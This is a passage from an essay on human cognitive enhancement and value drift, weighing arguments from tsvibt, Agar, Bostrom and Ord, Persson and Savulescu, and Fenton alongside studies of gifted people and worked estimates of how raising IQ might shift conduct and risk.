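tsvibt rates each method of enhancement for its risk of value drift, in the same table of numbers that he admits to having made up. The numbers are therefore worth little, but he gives reasons for putting brain emulation in last place. The methods differ in how much of an ordinary person they leave alone:

| Method | What it leaves alone | How values might change |
|---|---|---|
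| Embryo selection | Brain, body and childhood are all ordinary | Variants that also affect temperament; the parents' motives |
| Embryo editing | A human body and childhood, with a combination of variants nobody has had before | The same, with larger effects; outgrowing other people |
| Editing an adult's brain cells | Memories, habits and relationships | Side effects on mood and drive |
| Brain implants | Most of the brain | Stimulation of emotional circuits; sudden new abilities |
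| Brain emulation | Only what the scan and the software reproduce | Errors in copying the parts that produce emotion |

To emulate a brain, scientists would have to model the deep structures that matter most to emotion and desire. These are more varied than the outer layer, so modelling them would take much more work. A company might therefore have software that could reason before it had software that could care about anyone. Programmers would also fill gaps in their knowledge by trial and error, whereas a child's mind develops among people who love and correct it. The software could also outgrow a human brain, because it would not have to fit inside a skull.

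Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, reach a similar ranking for a different reason. They provisionally recommend biological enhancements over devices that replace brain tissue, because a person might not survive a gradual move to software. On one popular theory, a person survives only if enough of their memories, beliefs and personality continue. On another, a person is their living brain. The move could fail by either standard, and the person who wanted greater intelligence would then be replaced rather than enhanced.

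When a reader suggested that keeping values stable would be as hard in enhanced humans as in machines, tsvibt replied that humans begin with a great advantage. An enhanced child would still have a stomach, a childhood, a face that other people can read, and brain circuits that respond to someone else's pain. She would have only one pair of hands and couldn't redesign her own neurons by thinking about them. Researchers could also strengthen a treatment gradually and check how the first people turned out, though with embryos they would have to wait about twenty years each time.

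Having a human body and a human childhood is good protection against values that no human has ever held, but much weaker protection against cruelty, since cruel people such as Hermann Göring had both.

### Would people protect their own values?

People who expect enhancement to go well often argue that nobody would knowingly choose to become worse. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took it. Someone with good values thus has a reason to keep them, and greater intelligence should make it easier to see which changes to avoid.

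The reply works when people know what the pill does. Parkinson's patients took their tablets to move more easily, and for years hardly anyone knew that the drugs could lead to gambling. If Paul is right, people can't appreciate some changes in advance, even with an accurate label. They must also decide whether to accept the first enhancement without the intelligence it would give them.

A series of small changes could also lead people to values they would have rejected at the start. In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi might accept, since he could do a lot of good with the money, but he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when he considered a second pill. Suppose he accepts any pill that lowers his current reluctance by up to 5% and refuses anything stronger. He would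 refuse a single pill that cut his reluctance to 60% of its original level, but ten pills of 5% each would take him there, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a stopping point beforehand and give a friend some of his money to keep if he goes past it. Before a series of enhancements, people could similarly decide which changes would make them stop and ask an unenhanced friend to watch for them.

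*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues more hopefully that people who understand their own minds control their values better, and that intelligence improves this understanding. A more intelligent person would know more about how rewards work in the brain and could notice sooner that flattery or an implant was changing her. The writer admits that few people try to keep their values steady, and that a depressed person can want to enjoy life again without knowing how. The post also mentions a patient who neglected everything else to keep pressing the button of a brain electrode that gave her erotic pleasure. The writer expects most such traps to make people less capable, and so less dangerous, but concedes that some, such as caring less about outsiders, would leave their abilities intact.

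Experiments suggest that people are poor at observing their own values. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 Swedes a questionnaire on moral issues and secretly reversed two of each person's answers. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. Intelligence may not help much. In the same year, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who scored higher on cognitive tests were just as likely to believe they were less biased than others, and if anything slightly more likely. A person who became less kind might therefore notice the change later than the people around her, even if she were very intelligent.

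One reader of the post put more trust in a record of keeping promises, especially when keeping them required sacrifice and would have brought no reward. He worried that long reflection could turn general kindness into a preference for creating new, happier beings over looking after the people who already exist. He thought a promise to particular people would be harder to reinterpret.

### Values drift without enhancement

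Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that values were ever as fixed as this discussion assumes. In a talk for the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he suggested that much of what people call their values changes with their faction or with the symbols their group has gathered around. He observed that decision theorists treat beliefs as changing with evidence and values as constant, which makes drift sound alarming. Hanson also thinks that human culture can produce a very wide range of values without technology.

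He does not find this reassuring. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he discusses how cultures change even their deepest values. Elsewhere he has argued that when there were many small cultures, those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today's cultures are fewer and larger, and wealth and peace protect them from their mistakes, so bad changes can last longer. His usual example is the fall in birth rates.

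If Hanson is right, values will change even without enhancement, so it is unfair to compare enhancement with a world in which they stay fixed. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* notes that early Christians would probably consider many liberal churches heretical. That shift happened without any genetic modification. For a worried parent, the relevant question is how much an enhancement would add to the changes that schools, employers and phones will cause anyway.

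Enhancement could, however, change values in a new way. *The future of values* points out that every generation so far has been much the same genetically, which has limited how far culture could take people from ordinary human feelings. However strange a society became, its next generation of babies would want affection. Parents who chose embryos for their temperament could remove that limit. If they raised the average level of some trait by a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, then after ten generations the average child would have more of it than about five-sixths of people do today. No generation would have noticed much difference from its parents, yet the total change would be good if the trait was compassion and bad if it was ruthlessness.

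### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that people should reject radical enhancement, which would take their abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks that much of what makes a human life worth living, including friendships, sports and stories, has value for humans in particular. A being with a vastly greater mind might have good reason to find these things dull. Someone who became such a being would lose what he now loves and would not miss it. Agar's objection doesn't depend on radically enhanced people being cruel.

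In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar adds that more of an ability is not always better for the person who has it. People admire a great marathon runner partly because they can imagine doing what she does much more slowly. A runner with mechanical legs could finish sooner but would interest them less. He also thinks very large changes would weaken people's connection to their own past, because they would struggle to understand why they had once cared so much about a wedding or a football match.

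Nick Bostrom's essay *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) contains a natural reply. Children also lose interest in things they love. A six-year-old girl may be unable to imagine life without her toy rabbit, but keeping her six forever wouldn't be kind. As an adult, she can find her old passion for the rabbit touching without wanting that passion back. Perhaps a radically enhanced person would feel the same about marathons.

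Agar's argument partly holds up against this comparison. A girl grows up among adults who have already been through the same change and can tell her roughly what to expect, and most children want to be like them. But nobody has been through the radical enhancement he warns against. Psychologists have also found that people think losing moral character would change who a person is more than losing most other traits would. So if radical enhancement altered a man's conscience, his family might feel they had lost him, even if he said he had never been happier.

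His argument applies much more to tsvibt's goal of people seven standard deviations above the mean than to a gain of 30 IQ points. Such a gain would take an average person to 130, and plenty of people who already score that enjoy weddings and football like everyone else. tsvibt stops at seven because each further change to the process that makes humans adds to the risk, but a person at that level would already be more intelligent than anyone whose life could show us what to expect.

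## From present evidence to an enhanced population

Suppose a country raised everybody's IQ by 45 points, or three standard deviations, and nobody's values drifted along the way. The simplest way to forecast how its people would behave is to take the link between IQ and conduct today and extend it:

average shift in conduct = r × c × d

Here r is the correlation between IQ and good conduct, c is the share of that correlation that comes from intelligence improving conduct, and d is the gain in IQ in standard deviations. The predicted shift in conduct is also in standard deviations. A shift of 1 would mean that the average enhanced person behaves about as well as someone now in the best-behaved sixth of the population.

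Measured correlations vary a lot between kinds of conduct, so r = 0.15 is only an illustration. If the whole correlation is causal, c is 1 and the shift is 0.15 × 1 × 3 = 0.45. If conduct follows a bell curve, 67% of enhanced people would then behave better than today's median person. If only a third of the correlation is causal, the shift is 0.15 and 56% would, compared with 50% without enhancement.

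| Gain in IQ | Share of the correlation that is causal | Average shift | Better than today's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | All | 0.30 | 62% |
| 30 points | A third | 0.10 | 54% |
| 45 points | All | 0.45 | 67% |
| 45 points | A third | 0.15 | 56% |

Even in the most favourable row, a third of enhanced people would behave worse than today's median. A forecast like this can support the weak form of the prediction, that enhanced people would tend to be better, but not the strong form.

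The hardest number to estimate is c, because upbringing and inherited temperament may account for part of the link between intelligence and conduct. It could even be negative. If people with high IQs also tend to inherit calm temperaments, greater intelligence could make people behave slightly worse even though intelligence and good conduct are positively correlated overall.

### What the forecast takes for granted

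The formula gives every IQ point the same effect, so going from 144 to 145 improves conduct as much as going from 100 to 101, but most studies include few people above 130. If the benefit stopped there, an average person who gained 45 points would get only 30 points' worth of improvement, and the largest shift in the table would fall from 0.45 to 0.30. The benefit seems likely to level off somewhat, since intelligence is less closely correlated with maturity among mature people than among immature ones. Some kinds of conduct also have a natural limit, since someone with no criminal convictions can't have fewer.

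The forecast also assumes that society stays the same. Some benefits of a high IQ, such as a better job, come from being cleverer than other people and would shrink if everybody gained 45 points. But the forecast could also underestimate the benefits of enhancement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, weaker players learned to cooperate when they played with stronger ones, so people might behave better among enhanced neighbours than if they alone were enhanced. Nobody can estimate the size of either effect from a correlation within today's population.

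Finally, the correlation comes from people who grew up with the intelligence they have. To use it as a forecast, we have to assume that an implant at 40 or an edited embryo would have the same effect as ordinary differences in intelligence, and that the effect would be about the same size for everyone. If an enhancement made most people a little kinder and a few people much colder, the formula might predict the average correctly but miss the change in those few, which would matter most.

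### Studies of exceptionally able people

Researchers can check whether the relationship between intelligence and conduct stays linear at high IQs by looking at people who already have IQs of around 145. In the 1920s the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 very bright children, most of them Californians with IQs of 135 or more. He reported that they were less likely than other children to exaggerate what they knew or to cheat when tempted, and that a typical nine-year-old in the group did as well on his character tests as an average twelve-year-old.

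These children were further ahead in puzzles than in character. IQ scores at the time compared a child's "mental age" with their real age, so a nine-year-old with an IQ of 150 solved puzzles like a child of thirteen and a half. The children may also have just been growing up early, in which case the others would catch up.

Terman's sample is also a poor guide to causes. The Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving* notes that he included few poor children and almost no non-white ones, and that he wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, which made his data on their later success harder to interpret. Warne (2018) thinks Terman's readiness to form strong opinions from weak data was a more serious fault, and that earlier critics overlooked it.

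According to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023), the children's homes were about one standard deviation above average in social status, so their good health might have come from money rather than ability. David Lubinski and Lloyd Humphreys later tried to separate the two using data on 95,650 American tenth-graders. They compared the most able 1% with the most privileged 1%, and the able students were healthier. We could learn something about c by making the same comparison for honesty.

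The largest modern study is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. It began in 1971 with a plan to follow more than 5,000 people for 50 years, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Most qualified by taking the SAT, the college entrance test, at around age 13. The SAT is hard enough to separate very able children from extraordinarily able ones, whereas both groups would get top marks on a test for their own age.

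*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), by the study's directors, reports no point beyond which more ability stops mattering. It divides over 2,300 people in the top 1% into quarters by their scores at 13. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication or a very high income. In two more selective groups, with mathematical or verbal scores in the top one in 10,000, 44% and 37% had earned doctorates, compared with under 2% of the public.

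Achievement seems to keep rising with intelligence in a roughly straight line well past 130. But none of the eight questions Lubinski and Benbow set out to answer is about crime, honesty or generosity. They report that one participant argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court and another made over $100,000 a year playing poker, but not whether either of them treats people well.

The study did measure interests and values, which varied widely among people of similar ability. Participants' interests and values at 13 helped predict their careers decades later, and in their thirties they differed greatly in how many hours they were willing to work. These results don't suggest that very high ability leads people to share the same priorities. *Are gifted adolescents more satisfied with their lives than their non-gifted peers?* adds that both Terman's group and the later one were satisfied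 with their lives, but this doesn't show that they were unselfish, since selfish people can be satisfied too.

Research on younger people has a similar gap. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, found no major studies of how gifted young people fare on objective measures of quality of life other than academic achievement. *Doing Well and Doing Good* found that many gifted Korean students valued civic responsibility as well as success, while others put little weight on either, but these were the students' own statements about their goals. James Oleson's survey of high-IQ adults is one of the few direct checks on conduct at this level of intelligence. The adults admitted to more offending than his controls, which counts against the forecast, but the way he recruited them makes this weak evidence.

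We therefore have better evidence that people keep getting more capable as IQ rises than that they keep behaving better. This is uncomfortable, because enhancement would also make the people who behave worst more capable.

### Why harming is easier than benefiting

Persson and Savulescu worry more about such people than about the average. They start from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people on an ordinary day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save as many. To save a life, you have to come across someone in danger and be able to remove the danger.

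John Harris finds this claim absurd and cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that hardly anyone is ever in Schuringa's position. Charity looks like a better counterexample, since most people in rich countries could save hundreds of lives by donating to effective aid agencies. Persson and Savulescu answer that donors can do so much good only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built the agencies. For a fair comparison, they ask us to imagine equally efficient agencies for killing people that anyone could legally pay.

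They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stay up but falls if someone removes one. Destroying a complex thing usually takes less knowledge than maintaining it. They also argue that killing a person does more harm than saving her does good, because after a rescue many other things still have to go right for her to live well. This conflicts with their own definition of a benefit, which is how much better off an act leaves a person than she would otherwise have been. If a lifeguard pulls a woman out of the sea and she lives happily for another 40 years, he has given her the same 40 years that a murderer would have taken by killing her that day.

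Their main argument does not depend on that step, only on the claim that harm is easy to cause and the fact that the world contains a great many people. If one person in ten million wants to kill as many others as possible, there are about 800 such people alive. Since the mid-twentieth century, a few governments have had weapons that could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain comparable power this century, for example through biological weapons or artificial intelligence. They call an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever "Ultimate Harm". Nobody could do as much good, because nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

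They conclude from this that scientific progress is bad in one respect, and that cognitive enhancement would make it worse by speeding it up. Harris took them to oppose both scientific progress and cognitive enhancement, all things considered. They deny this, though they have also suggested that technological progress since about the time of the first nuclear weapons has been bad overall, and will remain so for as long as people can't handle its results responsibly.

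In the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the journalist Ronald Bailey replies, much as Pinker might, that violence declined while IQ scores rose. His figures for wars stop around 2008, and deaths in war have risen since, above all in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Even a longer decline wouldn't answer Persson and Savulescu's argument. They accept that modern wars have killed a much smaller share of people than tribal wars did. They are worried about a single event that has never happened, and a long record of falling murder rates is little evidence of how likely it is.

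### The worst few in the worked example

Extending the forecast shows how average conduct could improve while danger rises. Suppose that only people whose conduct is at least three standard deviations below today's average cause serious harm. On a bell curve, that is about 1,350 people in every million. If the 45-point enhancement shifts everyone upwards by 0.45 standard deviations, the same threshold is 3.45 standard deviations below the new average, and only about 280 people in a million fall below it. If the shift is 0.15, about 820 do.

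| | All of the correlation is causal | A third is causal |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in conduct | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Dangerous people become rarer by a factor of | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Expected harm if each can do ten times as much | 2.1 times today's | 6 times today's |
| Expected harm if defences also improve fivefold | 0.4 times today's | 1.2 times today's |

A small shift in the average makes a surprisingly large difference to the extremes. Here it divides the number of dangerous people by 4.8 if intelligence explains the whole correlation, and by 1.7 if it explains a third. But if each dangerous person can do ten times as much harm, expected harm still rises, to 2.1 times today's level in the first case and about 6 times in the second. Defences include everything that limits the damage, such as vaccines, detectives and locks on laboratory doors. If they become five times as effective, expected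 harm falls to less than half of today's level in the first case, but ends up slightly above today's level in the second.

The tenfold and fivefold figures are invented, so the table can't show whether enhancement would be dangerous, but it does show what we need to find out. Expected harm falls only if dangerous people become rarer by a larger factor than the damage each can do increases, after allowing for better defences. How much rarer they become depends on r and c, which researchers can at least study.

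The result also depends a lot on how much people vary. Suppose enhancement improves average conduct by 0.15 but affects people unevenly, widening the spread by 10%. The number of people below the old danger line would then rise to about 2,090 in a million, roughly 50% more than today. A trial that measured only average behaviour would detect the improvement but miss this increase.

### The cost of not enhancing

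In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton replies that people who refuse enhancement also run risks. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, and thought it almost crazy to buy a ticket. Fenton objects that the prize is small only for people who already live well. A farmer whose crops keep failing, or a parent whose child has an incurable disease, could gain a great deal from faster science.

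She also argues that a world without enhancement could destroy itself anyway, for example through climate change. Enhanced scientists might learn to undo the effects of carbon, and enhanced economists might persuade brighter politicians to pay for clean energy. If humanity can't solve the problem in time without them, deciding against enhancement would be fatal.

This example is less convincing now than when Fenton wrote. She thought that people would almost certainly fail to find a solution without new forms of enhancement, but unenhanced engineers and manufacturers have since cut the price of solar panels by roughly 90%. Enhancement is also slow. A person born from an embryo that parents choose this year won't be running a laboratory until the 2050s. Her general point is stronger than her example, though, because there will be other dangers, including some that nobody has thought of yet.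 Any estimate of the risk that enhancement would add should therefore also count the risk it would remove.

Persson and Savulescu admit that finding the moral treatments they want would take a lot more science. Fenton objects that if cognitive enhancement speeds up science, slowing the enhancement would also delay those treatments. Gordon and Ragonese make a similar objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu respond by asking why society can't pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. The remaining dispute is about the order in which the results would arrive. If strong cognitive enhancement came thirty years before any useful moral treatment, the world would spend those thirty years in the situation Persson and Savulescu fear.

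tsvibt accepts that hurting is easier than helping and draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. A lack of ideas therefore holds back helpers much more than it holds back people who want to do damage, so extra brainpower should do more for the helpers. tsvibt adds that many important problems allow only one attempt. People who can't learn by trial and error have to get the answer right by thinking, which makes intelligence more valuable.

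Persson and Savulescu's own smallpox example fits this argument well. They say English settlers spread the disease by handing out infected blankets, which required no medical knowledge, whereas protecting people against it took sophisticated research. People with another 45 IQ points would have been little better at handing out blankets, but might have developed a vaccine sooner.

The argument is weaker for the worst cases. Persson and Savulescu also mention the possibility of modifying smallpox to kill nearly everyone who catches it, which would take great skill. Very few people now have both the skill and the wish to do this. Extra intelligence would help defenders more against crude attacks, but it could remove the main protection against sophisticated ones, which is that most murderous people aren't capable of carrying them out.

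### Wide and narrow access

The number of people who get enhanced may matter as much as what enhancement does to each of them. Fenton draws on the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argues that some enhancements have "network effects", so that each person benefits more when others have them too. Literacy is an example, since writing a letter is useful only if the recipient can read it. His argument counters the common assumption that individuals would get the benefits of enhancement while society bore the risks.

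tsvibt's hope that a moral majority would restrain people who depart from its rules also depends on wide access. If only a small group has a powerful technology, people who already reject those rules could take control of it, or the group could start to reject them once it had little to fear from anyone else. If everybody has it, auditors become cleverer along with fraudsters. The fivefold improvement in defences in the worked example would therefore need fairly wide access, because an unenhanced detective would have trouble keeping up with an enhanced poisoner.

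But narrow access also means fewer dangerous people with enhanced abilities. Suppose only 1% of the population gets the 45 points, each dangerous person among them can do ten times as much harm as before, and defences stay the same. Total harm would rise by about 1% if intelligence explains the whole correlation, or by about 5% if it explains a third. For total harm to double, each dangerous enhanced person would have to do about 490 times as much harm as before in the first case, or about 170 times as much in the second. A burglar probably couldn't do that, but a dictator plausibly could. Narrow access is therefore most dangerous when a few enhanced people can take over a government or a weapon, and we can learn little about how likely that is from ordinary crime.

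Wide access also has a weakness, as tsvibt acknowledges, because majorities restrain people sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. The first British campaigners against the slave trade, for example, departed from accepted morality. A more intelligent majority might have listened to them sooner or been better at silencing them.

Early access would probably be narrow, since embryo selection is already expensive. Even if a government later made a method free, children from the first wealthy families to use it would be adults before most people's enhanced children finished school. They would have had years to get used to being the only enhanced people.

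### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that many people oppose enhancement because they prefer whatever already exists. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable supply while others had a cheaper one with more power cuts. About 60% of the customers with reliable power and 58% of those with more power cuts wanted to keep what they had. Only 6% of each group wanted to switch to the other service. Habit seems to explain these answers better than any difference in what the two groups needed.

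Bostrom and Ord propose detecting this bias by asking about the opposite change. Someone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad overall should say whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks both would be bad, she is claiming that people now have almost exactly the best level of intelligence for society. Evolution did not select for what is best for society, so this would be a remarkable coincidence that she needs to explain.

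Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might give. First, she might say that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. They reply that evolution favoured whatever helped people leave descendants in the Stone Age, when it was hard to find enough food to support a large brain. Second, the change may be disruptive, since schools would have to rewrite their lessons, but the disruption would happen only once and the benefits would last. Third, enhancement may be risky, but it could also reduce risks such as pandemics, and some of its benefits may be as hard for us to foresee as music would have been for our ape-like ancestors. Finally, she may believe that we owe nothing to people who don't exist yet, and so have no duty to create cleverer ones. They reply that existing people would benefit too, for example from cleverer doctors in their old age.

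They also offer a second version, the Double Reversal Test. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and doctors have a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start unless somebody adds more. Hardly anyone would want to add more. But if people would accept a rise in intelligence in this case, they should also accept one when there has been no poison.

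The story may be weaker evidence than it seems. People have reasons to object to poisoning the water that have nothing to do with what level of intelligence is best, and brain damage can affect self-control and mood as well as IQ. Another of Bostrom and Ord's examples, that nobody would eat lead paint to become less intelligent, has the same problem. Lead also makes people more impulsive, so an aversion to eating it isn't a judgement about intelligence alone.

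Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement method is medically safe and affordable, and they leave open whether some enhancements would be wrong even if the results were good. They say that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. A gain of 5 points fits the test much better than a gain of 45. They also admit that a person who cares about equality has a principled reason to dislike making someone's life either better or worse if it is now about as good as the average, because both changes would increase inequality. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think, and that they missed a way to justify the present state of affairs.

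The test also addresses a different question from whether enhanced people would be better people. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the consequences of enhancement would be good overall. The consequences could be good even if enhanced people were as selfish as people are now, for example if they cured cancer.

tsvibt applies the test to the risk of human extinction from AI in three lines. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, the present level is unlikely to be the best one, and so raising intelligence would probably help. He adds that this is not really a proof. A critic who shares Persson and Savulescu's worries has a fairly good answer to it, because knowledge is hard to get rid of. If everyone became less intelligent tomorrow, the nuclear weapons would still be there, with less capable people looking after them. If everyone became more intelligent, somebody might invent something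 worse. She can therefore believe that both changes would be dangerous without supposing that evolution hit on the ideal IQ. Bostrom and Ord could reply that cleverer people would also be better at working out how to get rid of the weapons safely. They probably would be, but governments have known how to dismantle a warhead for decades, and they still keep thousands of them.
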